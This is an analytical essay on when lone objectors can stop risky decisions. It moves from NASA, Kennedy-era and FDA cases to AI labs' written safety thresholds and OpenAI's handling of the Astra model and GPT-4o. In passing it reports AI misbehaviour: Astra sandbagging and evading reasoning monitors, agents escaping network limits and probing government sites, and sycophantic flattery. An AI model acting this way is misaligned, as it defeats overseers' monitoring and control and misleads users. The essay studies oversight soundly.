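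The engineers' analysis made their case harder to argue. They used software that its developers had tested on debris of up to three cubic inches, while the foam was about 400 times that size. The software predicted damage deeper than the wing's protective tiles, but the engineers discounted this because it usually overestimated damage. They reported that they had not found a threat to the flight, and stressed how uncertain they were. A manager gave Ham's team a spoken summary without the engineers' charts, and nobody there asked a technical question.

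Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. Even with pictures, NASA would have had to attempt a repair or a rescue to save them. Ham had said early on that there wasn't much anyone could do about foam damage during the flight, which made the pictures seem less worthwhile. Rocha had a team of allies, but none of them sat on the committee that made the decision.

### Kennedy's advisers in 1961 and 1962

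In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in a CIA-planned attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on President Kennedy's staff, had sent Kennedy memos against the plan but said little in meetings. In his memoir *A Thousand Days* (1965), he wrote that he "bitterly reproached" himself for this silence. Senator William Fulbright denounced the plan to Kennedy and his advisers two weeks before the landing, but most of those who gave an opinion supported it.

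Kennedy had inherited the plan from President Eisenhower, and the exiles were already training in Guatemala. If he cancelled it, he would have to find somewhere to send an armed brigade whose members might criticize him publicly. Preparations would continue unless he stopped them, so critics had to give him a reason to stop them.

Kennedy's own doubts changed the plan, possibly for the worse. He thought the first landing site, near the town of Trinidad, was too conspicuous, so the CIA chose the Bay of Pigs, where swamps cut the exiles off from the mountains they might have fled to. He also cancelled an air strike planned for the morning of the landing. A dissenter who gets a plan changed but not stopped should check that the changed plan still makes sense.

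In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy's advisers included Dean Rusk, Robert McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, who had all been in office during the Bay of Pigs invasion. On the first day, Kennedy and most of the group leaned towards an air strike. McNamara raised the idea of a naval blockade, and George Ball, the under-secretary of state, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Over the next few days, more advisers came to support the blockade, including Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother.

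The procedure had changed since 1961. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that his advisers would talk more freely. They split up to write separate cases for a blockade and an air strike, then exchanged papers and criticised them. By 20 October Kennedy favoured the blockade. He confirmed his choice the next day, after the general in charge of planning the air strike told him that it was not certain to destroy every missile.

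The closest thing to a successful lone dissenter was Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, on 27 October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had suggested in a private letter that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. He then publicly demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy thought he would have to accept the second proposal, but Thompson told him that he disagreed and that Khrushchev might still settle for the first. Kennedy agreed to try. But he also had his brother privately assure the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would go, so it is hard to know how much Thompson's argument achieved.

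None of these advisers could veto an attack. In one respect, their task was easier than persuading a committee, because Kennedy alone would decide, and he hadn't yet committed himself publicly.

### Two drugs at the FDA

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill popular in Europe. The agency considered the application routine and gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey (Warsh, 2018). The law required manufacturers to provide evidence that a drug was safe before selling it, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*.

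The default was less cautious than this suggests. In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that a drug gained approval automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. But a reviewer could declare an application incomplete and list what was missing. Kelsey did this on 10 November, just as her time ran out, and the letter restarted the 60-day clock, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*

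Kelsey also had two allies, a chemist and a pharmacologist who reviewed the same application and both found problems with it. A serious problem in any one of the three reviews was enough to hold up the drug. Kelsey's main complaint was that many of the doctors' reports were "more testimonials than scientific studies". Early in 1961 she read in a medical journal that some long-term users had developed painful nerve damage. She asked Merrell for more evidence of safety, including in pregnancy.

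Merrell kept calling the FDA because it wanted thalidomide on sale before Christmas, when sedatives sold best. In September 1961 it brought doctors who had tested the drug to a meeting with the agency. The doctors stopped criticizing the FDA when someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data. Two months later, the German manufacturer withdrew the drug after reports linked it to severe birth defects, and in March 1962 Merrell withdrew its American application.

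The news from Germany surprised Kelsey, who had not foreseen missing limbs and described her objections as largely theoretical. She didn't need to predict the harm, because Merrell had to show that the drug was safe.

Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, could block only the sale of thalidomide. Merrell, the company seeking approval, had already given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for trials, which did not then need the FDA's permission. The agency later traced ten cases of limb defects to those supplies.

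The FDA's advisers on aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, had no such power. The FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2020) describes the committee's function as giving advice and recommendations. Two large trials of the drug had produced conflicting results. In November 2020 the FDA asked the committee whether the more favourable trial could reasonably serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten advisers voted no and one was uncertain.

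The vote on an earlier question was slightly more favourable. When the FDA asked the advisers to consider the favourable trial without regard to the other one, one voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain, according to Biogen's *Update on FDA Advisory Committee’s Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2020). Oakes's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (2020) reported that some advisers objected to how the agency had framed its questions. The advisers also had support inside the FDA, whose statistical review criticised the evidence, although its clinical review was glowing (Alzforum, *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*). In March 2021 three of the advisers argued against approval in a medical journal.

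The FDA approved aducanumab in June through accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease to be sold based on an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Here the effect was a reduction in amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. Dunn (2021), in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, told the committee's chair that the advisers had not directly discussed accelerated approval.

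The FDA's advisers had also voted on a related question about aducanumab's biological effects. According to Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*, five said yes, six were uncertain and none said no. The FDA found a legal route to approval that relied on evidence of these effects, which was the evidence its advisers doubted least.

Three advisers resigned, as BNN Bloomberg's *Harvard expert quits FDA panel as Biogen drug furor grows* reported. Two had voted against the drug, and the third had sat out the November meeting because he had already criticised the trial results in public. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, complained that the FDA had specifically excluded the question of approving a drug for lowering amyloid alone. If an advisory group answers only the question it is given, a decision-maker can therefore bypass its advice by later basing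 the decision on a different question.

### Formal power, time and persuasion

| Case | Sincere objection? | Allies | If nobody acted | Who had to prove their case | Dissenters' formal power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Yes | Other engineers | No launch without the contractor's approval | In practice, those who wanted to wait | None; their company could refuse approval | Thiokol reversed its advice and NASA launched |
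| Columbia | Yes | The whole damage-assessment team | No pictures, and the flight continued | Those who wanted pictures | None | NASA took no pictures |
| Bay of Pigs | Yes | A few, who did not work together | Preparations continued | In practice, the critics | None | The invasion went ahead |
| Missile crisis | Yes | A growing group | No attack | Both sides defended written plans | None | Kennedy chose a blockade |
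| Thalidomide | Yes | Two other reviewers | Approval after 60 days | The manufacturer | Could declare the application incomplete | Merrell withdrew its application in 1962 |
| Aducanumab | Yes | Nearly the whole committee | No sale | The manufacturer | Advice only | The FDA approved the drug |

These six cases are weak evidence that formal power and a default of waiting matter more than a good argument. Kelsey, the only dissenter who could personally block the decision, succeeded, and four of the five groups without that power failed. But if the two successes had fallen among the six cases by chance, Kelsey's case would have been one of them a third of the time.

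The Challenger teleconference is a better test, because the people and arguments stayed the same while Thiokol's formal position changed. At 10.30 p.m. the engineers' objection was Thiokol's official advice, and Hardy would not recommend launching against it. Half an hour later, Boisjoly and Thompson still objected, but their managers had changed the company's advice and the objection no longer stopped the launch. Kelsey's case contains a similar contrast, since her doubts kept thalidomide out of pharmacies but did not prevent its use in trials.

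A default of waiting gives less protection than a veto. Aducanumab could not be sold without FDA approval, but the FDA approved it. Waiting does give a dissenter more time, which may help a good deal. Kelsey held up thalidomide for over a year, and in that time reports of nerve damage and then birth defects reached her. Kennedy's advisers had several days to work out what an air strike would involve, while Thiokol's engineers had only one evening to make their case against the launch.

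Argument still mattered. Kennedy's advisers had no other means of influence in 1962, and Thiokol's engineers might have done better with a stronger presentation. Investigators later looked at all the earlier shuttle flights, including those without damage, and found O-ring damage on every launch below 61°F but on only four of the 21 at or above that temperature. Boisjoly could have used this comparison to answer the point about the leak at 75°F.

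The aducanumab advisers had allies, but that wasn't enough because none of them had power over the decision. Every objection in the six cases was sincere, so the cases can't add to the evidence from experiments that compared real dissenters with devil's advocates.

A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in much the same position as an aducanumab adviser, while the position of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer may be closer to Kelsey's.

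### Groupthink

The Yale psychologist Irving Janis explained decisions like the Bay of Pigs differently. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop judging their options realistically. He expected this mostly in groups that were under stress, cut off from outside opinion, and led by someone who made their preference clear. Members then keep their doubts to themselves and mistake one another's silence for agreement.

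Some group members also become what Janis called "mindguards", who protect the leader from unwelcome opinions. According to Schlesinger, Robert Kennedy took him aside before the Bay of Pigs invasion, said the president had made up his mind, and told him to stop pushing his objections.

Janis used the missile crisis as an example of how a similar group could avoid groupthink. He recommended much of what Kennedy had done, including having leaders hold back their own views at first, having separate groups work on the same problem, and having outside experts challenge the members. But the two cases can't show that the new procedure made the difference. By 1962 Kennedy had already had a humiliating failure, and a mistake could have started a nuclear war, so he had good reasons to be more careful under any procedure.

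Experiments have given Janis's groupthink theory only partial support. *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis* (Flowers, 1977) found that groups proposed more solutions when their leaders encouraged discussion, but that how close-knit the groups were made little difference. Leana's 1985 experiment also supported Janis on directive leaders, but members of close-knit groups withheld less information than members of the other groups, the opposite of what Janis had predicted.

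In *Assessing Political Group Dynamics*, Tetlock and colleagues (1992) had people rate historical accounts of decisions that Janis had discussed. Signs of groupthink were associated with poor procedures and leadership, but not with how close or stressed the group was. Janis's advice to leaders has therefore held up better than his explanation of what causes groupthink.

Records released after Janis wrote also weakened his main example. Kramer (1998) argued in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* that Kennedy worried more about how cancelling the invasion would look politically than about keeping his group together. If so, a more outspoken Schlesinger might have changed the discussion without changing the decision.

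Groupthink doesn't explain the other cases well. Thiokol's engineers said what they thought, and their managers overruled them. The aducanumab committee was nearly unanimous against the drug.

### How the abnormal became normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal over years of flights that returned safely, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Her account of the disaster does not depend on anyone suppressing dissent. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan also blamed "structural secrecy", the poor communication between the agency's many layers.

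Much of the record supports her. The Rogers Commission found that managers at NASA and Thiokol first overlooked the joint's faulty design, then didn't fix it once they knew about it, and finally accepted the risk. After a flight in 1985 with serious O-ring damage, NASA formally restricted further launches, but Mulloy waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The most senior launch officials didn't know about the restriction or the waivers.

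It was hard for Boisjoly to object on the eve of the launch because he was asking NASA to ground the shuttle over a problem that his company had repeatedly accepted. One of the charts he used came unchanged from an earlier presentation and also set out the reasons for continuing to fly.

The Columbia accident developed similarly. Two flights earlier, foam had struck a booster, and managers had classified the foam loss as less serious than previous ones. The next flight's safety review accepted this. During Columbia's mission, Ham called the reasoning in that review "lousy", although she had attended and not questioned it. Anyone who now argued that foam could destroy a shuttle was contradicting a decision that many of the same people had just made. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also compared the accident to Challenger, but Vaughan wrote most of that chapter of its report, so the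 comparison is not independent support for her theory.

Her account explains why the engineers' warning sounded weak better than it explains why Thiokol's managers reversed their position. The commission concluded that they did so at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Fear also played some part at NASA, where members of the Columbia team told investigators that people who raised contrary views risked ridicule. A group can get used to a danger and also make it unpleasant for people to point it out.

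If Vaughan is right, the best time to object is when a group first makes an exception. A tester who lets one model ship with an unexplained result will find it harder to hold back the next model over the same result, because colleagues can reply that nothing went wrong last time.

### The dissenters nobody remembers

People study these cases because of how they ended, which makes dissenters look wiser than they usually are. Suppose engineers object to 100 launches and are right about ten. Managers can't tell which ten, and they overrule half of the correct objections and half of the mistaken ones. Of the 50 launches that go ahead, five end in disaster and 45 go well. Investigators examine the five disasters and find a correct warning before each one, even though 90 of the 100 objections were mistaken.

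The 50 launches that managers stopped are no easier to learn from, because nobody finds out which five would have failed. Thalidomide is unusual because other countries sold the drug, so people could see what Kelsey had prevented.

Some dissenters in the same records were wrong. During the missile crisis, the heads of the armed forces objected strongly to the blockade, and the air force chief, Curtis LeMay, compared it to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Fulbright, who had been right about the Bay of Pigs, told Kennedy in 1962 that invading Cuba would be better than a blockade. The Americans did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons. Kelsey said that in an earlier job at a medical journal, she had rejected some articles she would later have accepted. Those mistakes did little harm, because other journals published the articles.

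Aducanumab is harder to judge. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, limited its coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen dropped it in 2024. Those decisions seem to favour the advisers. But two later drugs that also remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed patients' decline in large trials. The advisers may have been right that the evidence was too weak in 2020, and the FDA may also have been right that removing amyloid can help.

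Hindsight affects the witnesses too. Challenger's launch director told the commission that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation. He may have meant it, but he said it after seven people had died. Mulloy had known about the recommendation and still wanted to launch.

Six famous cases can't show that labs should give dissenters more power, because they leave out nearly all the times when a veto would have stopped something safe. They are better evidence about what decides an outcome. For example, Hardy was unwilling to launch over Thiokol's objection before anyone knew whether the engineers were right, so he would have deferred to a mistaken objection too.

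## How written safety thresholds change the burden of proof

Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide without proving it was harmful, because its manufacturer had to show it was safe. AI labs have written rules for themselves that can work similarly. Once a tester shows that a model has reached a capability threshold, they can tell colleagues "the condition for release isn't met" instead of "I think this is unsafe".

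Suppose a reviewer wants to stop the release of a model because they think it is good at hacking. Without a written rule, the reviewer has to convince colleagues that the model has this ability, that someone would misuse it, that the planned safeguards would fail, and that the harm would be serious enough to justify a delay. If the reviewer has an independent 70% chance of winning each point, the chance of winning all four is only 24%. If a written rule requires stronger safeguards for models with this ability, the reviewer has to win only the first point. The people who want to release the model must then show that their safeguards are good enough.

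### From a test score to a decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold, which generally requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, which also requires them during development.

The biology tests of Astra, the model that OpenAI delayed in August 2026, show how the rule works. A model reaches the High threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Astra's results on four tests for this:

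| Test | Score that suggests High | Astra's score | Astra's score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. With refusals counted this way, Astra passed three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High and required the matching safeguards. Without the adjustment, it would have passed only two. A reviewer who changes how refusals are counted may therefore affect a release more than one who argues eloquently about the danger of biological weapons.

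### Where judgement comes back in

OpenAI says the rating reflects both the test scores and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests are. That judgment can help someone arguing for a higher or a lower rating. For example, OpenAI thinks two of the four biology tests may have become too easy to be informative, so someone who wanted a lower rating could have argued for ignoring them.

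People also have to choose the threshold scores. OpenAI found this difficult for three new tests of Critical biological ability. It set provisional thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored below all three. A reviewer who thinks a threshold is too lenient needs to object before the results arrive, because a later objection will look like an attempt to change the standard to fit the result.

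The outcome also depends heavily on how the group treats uncertainty. Suppose the evidence suggests a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The objector loses if the group acts only when a crossing is more likely than not, but wins if it acts whenever it can't rule a crossing out. People can disagree about what "rule out" means, though, and the framework doesn't give a probability.

After a model crosses a threshold, the Safety Advisory Group must still judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. No test score can settle that, so a reviewer who has convinced others about the model's abilities may still be overruled on its release.

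### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out for Astra. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "we need a little longer to do this safely" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, 2026). Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, was proud that it was "erring on the side of caution",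 according to Constantin's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (2026).

The possible rating led OpenAI to expand its monitoring. The company already monitored training and tests in which its strongest models used tools, and after 7 August it monitored every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

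On 18 August the company also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The threshold may not have caused that pause, because OpenAI later wrote that it had paused this training after its models attacked Hugging Face. The company had disclosed the attack on 21 July, before it had the worrying results for Astra. However, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

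OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. At first, the company gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. It also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and added monitoring that could stop the model if it did something unauthorised.

The evidence for the rating was strong but not one-sided. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's access. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular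 saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone at OpenAI could reasonably have argued that Astra did not yet threaten "many" hardened systems, but the company chose the more cautious reading.

The timing of the rating was less helpful to anyone who wanted development to stop. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In mid-August Astra was only possibly Critical, and the company continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had restarted its largest run and judged the safeguards sufficient. An employee who wanted a complete halt in August could not cite a final rating, and in September the leadership could reply that the safeguards now existed.

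The public record doesn't show who argued for what. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to the system card, an internal report on safeguards informed the group's recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decided the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI's posts about Astra don't name anyone in the group or mention any disagreement. This record is consistent with either a unanimous group or one that overruled a single member.

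### Pauses that no threshold required

In late September OpenAI stopped training its latest models again. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that it did so hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) linked the pause to a separate incident on 20 September.

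In that incident, an agent training on search tasks found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The Chinese report *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026) says OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers responded three minutes later, but they took two and a half hours to end the task. Under a rule OpenAI had set in August for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. It isn't clear that the September alarm was serious enough for the rule to apply. TechSpot also reported that the kill switch had failed, and a rule requiring a pause is of little use if staff have no working way to carry it out.

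OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Under that standard, if the leadership is confident and one reviewer isn't, the reviewer can't name a condition that the company has failed to meet.

Anthropic also stopped some training after incidents, not because a model had crossed a threshold. In August it said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing"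 instead of ad hoc decisions.

### A threshold without safeguards behind it

When OpenAI rated Astra, the Preparedness Framework still didn't specify which safeguards a Critical model needed. In April 2025, the company had said it expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, complained that the company was improvising safeguards "at the moment of need". It also pointed out that the framework was 17 months old, even though OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. OpenAI said that its models were advancing quickly and that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. In the August post that disclosed the training pause, it also promised to revise the framework.

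This gap in the framework may at first have helped anyone who objected, because the rule is to halt if nobody has specified adequate safeguards. But the company can then write the missing standard for a model it already wants to release, knowing which standard the model can meet. In one set of tests, for example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, a large improvement on 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had other protections in place. But the framework had set no minimum, so a reviewer who thought 91.5% was too low couldn't say that Astra had failed.

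A threshold is also weaker if the company can break it with little penalty. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI risks penalties under California law if it violates its Frontier Governance Framework, the compliance document it published in May 2026. But that document leaves out the Preparedness Framework's commitment to halt development of Critical models. Anticipating the worry that the new document would replace the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2026) described the older one as the foundation of its approach, with practices that go beyond what the law requires. This is reassuring about OpenAI's intentions, but an employee who invokes the halt still relies mostly on a voluntary promise.

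### When a competitor goes first

The Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to change its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that changing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

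OpenAI's reason is that a careless competitor makes everyone less safe, which limits how much OpenAI can achieve by being careful. This is fair, but it brings back the general argument that the threshold was supposed to avoid, because a reviewer who has shown that a model is dangerous must now also show that releasing it would make the world more dangerous than it already is. The condition "stronger than the other developer's" may also require little, since a model that refuses 30% of harmful requests meets it if the competitor's model refuses 20%.

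People made this kind of argument about Astra almost at once. Nick Mo, the head of a security company, told Muncaster that models anyone could download already had similar abilities, so limiting access mainly hurt legitimate customers (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*). John Strand, who owns another security company, said AI companies could not be trusted to police themselves and needed outside oversight. If Mo is right about the downloadable models, the case for an exception is stronger, but OpenAI's posts about Astra don't invoke the clause.

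OpenAI's framework requires a public announcement when the company lowers its safeguards because of a competitor. But the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require an announcement if the group finds a risk more acceptable for that reason. A dissenting member should therefore ask whether the group would have approved the same safeguards if no competitor had a similar model.

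Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if a model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. The new version dropped the commitment to pause alone, and separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company couldn't achieve some of the strongest safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while competitors carried on wouldn't help anyone.

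Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, worried in the same article that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Without them, a lone objector also has a harder case to make. Under the old policy, an employee could point to a missing safeguard and say that Anthropic had promised to wait, but under the new one, the employee has to convince the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer that their overall assessment of the risk is wrong.

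The revision does give objectors some things in return, such as regular Risk Reports to criticise. A report that relies mainly on competitors' risks also needs approval from Anthropic's board and Trust. This is a better check than OpenAI's public announcement, because they can refuse before the release.

### New requirements in autumn 2026

In November OpenAI described stricter rules for handling its models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops training if its monitoring detects that a model has got online. For research work, a system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, compared with two and a half hours in September.

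These rules concern training more than release, but rules like these help a dissenter because anyone with access can time a shutdown. If it takes 50 seconds, colleagues can't easily call the result a matter of opinion.

OpenAI has also started letting outside organisations evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first to do this. Their findings could give an employee independent evidence that a model hasn't met a requirement. By early December, OpenAI did not seem to have published its promised revision of the Preparedness Framework.

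### Worries that no threshold covers

A threshold helps a lone objector most when it describes the exact danger that worries them, an agreed test already exists, and doubt counts against release. The Astra rating came close to meeting these conditions. A threshold can work against an objector who is worried about something else, because colleagues can reply that the company has already decided which risks matter and that the model passed.

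OpenAI's framework deliberately sets thresholds only for dangers that are measurable and whose harm is either immediate or impossible to undo. In 2025 OpenAI removed political persuasion from the framework and left it to other policies. A reviewer who thinks a model could slowly distort public debate therefore has no threshold to cite, however good the evidence is.

Astra had a problem that the thresholds don't fit well. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before they act. Its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that it had mostly seen this behavior when testers asked for it, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor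 to break safety restrictions overall.

The framework lists a model's ability to hide what it can do, or to undermine safeguards, only as a subject for further research, with no High or Critical level. But because Astra was rated Critical in cybersecurity, the case for its safeguards had to hold up against any such ability that OpenAI found. A reviewer worried about monitoring could therefore raise the problem under the cybersecurity rating. If Astra had been worse at hacking, the same reviewer would have had to persuade colleagues without a rule to cite.

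Even when a framework lists a danger, crossing the threshold for it may not restrict release. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is roughly the ability to give every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a very capable engineer as an assistant. Astra fell below that threshold. If a reviewer had proved otherwise, the framework would have required tighter security against theft and leaks, but no additional limits on release.

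An objector can try to get a risk added to OpenAI's framework if it isn't already listed. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the company's research on unlisted risks and can recommend changes to the framework. That could help with a later model, but a reviewer worried about next week's launch still has to persuade others without a written threshold for that risk.

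## What happened when staff and advisers objected to a release

Several groups of employees and advisers have objected to a launch when they had no written threshold to rely on. Outsiders know about these objections mostly because employees talked to reporters or a company later explained a mistake. More is known about objections at OpenAI than at other labs, possibly only because more of its staff have talked.

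### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later the Washington Post, in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024), reported that some of the company's safety staff had felt pressured to rush the tests in its new Preparedness Framework. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. Leaders had already chosen the launch date, and staff had one week for the tests. Invitations to the launch party went out before testing began.

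OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful. A member of its Preparedness team told the Post that the team had completed the tests on a tight schedule and that the company was rethinking how it ran them.

The staff objected that a week was too short, but they had no failed test to show. That made the objection hard to win with, because a decision-maker could answer that the week had produced acceptable results. Evidence that the model could explain how to make a toxin would have given the decision-maker a specific problem to fix.

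More time for testing GPT-4o might have produced different results. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that safety staff had worked 20-hour days and cleared the model on incomplete data, and that a later analysis found it more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's report on the model, published in August, rated its persuasiveness "medium", only just above "low", and the company's safety framework then allowed it to release medium-risk models. Nobody has publicly reconciled the two accounts. It is also unknown whether any employee formally asked for a delay, or whether such a request reached Sam Altman, the chief executive.

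The same Journal article reported that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had repeatedly held back products, including search and voice features, because she thought they weren't ready. She had authority over the work, unlike the safety testers, who had to ask someone else to wait.

The complaint about time came up again in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that people who tested OpenAI's models now had days for work that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI answered that it had become more efficient, partly through automated tests. Automation can save time on known problems, but it makes a tester who needs two months to discover a new one look slow.

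### The update that felt "slightly off"

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published an account of its mistakes, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had done well in automated tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gave a small group the new version while others kept the old one. Experienced staff then talked to the model, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more bothered by its tone and style, and none of them explicitly named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have quantified their concern.

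OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers solely because of testers' subjective complaints. It launched the update and later described the launch as "the wrong call". OpenAI's account does not say who decided, how many testers complained or whether any of them asked for a delay.

Sources told the New York Times that the complaints came from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, and that people who received the new version were more likely to come back each day (*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, 2025). So the objectors were specialists in the subject of their complaint, but OpenAI gave more weight to how often people used the product.

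The good test results were weaker evidence than they looked, and the testers' vague discomfort was closer to the problem. OpenAI had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal in training, and it thinks this weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so an A/B test that measures what people like will favour a sycophantic model. Adding more users to the test would not correct that bias.

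Testers had failed to stop the launch, but public complaints over the weekend led OpenAI to withdraw the model. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users volunteer to try models early.

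In principle, a tester's discomfort can now stop a launch. But OpenAI did not give testers a veto or say how many must complain, or how strongly. Whoever approves the launch still decides whether "slightly off" is serious enough to stop it. The promise helps testers most in the argument before that decision, because colleagues can no longer reply that OpenAI doesn't stop launches over feelings.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

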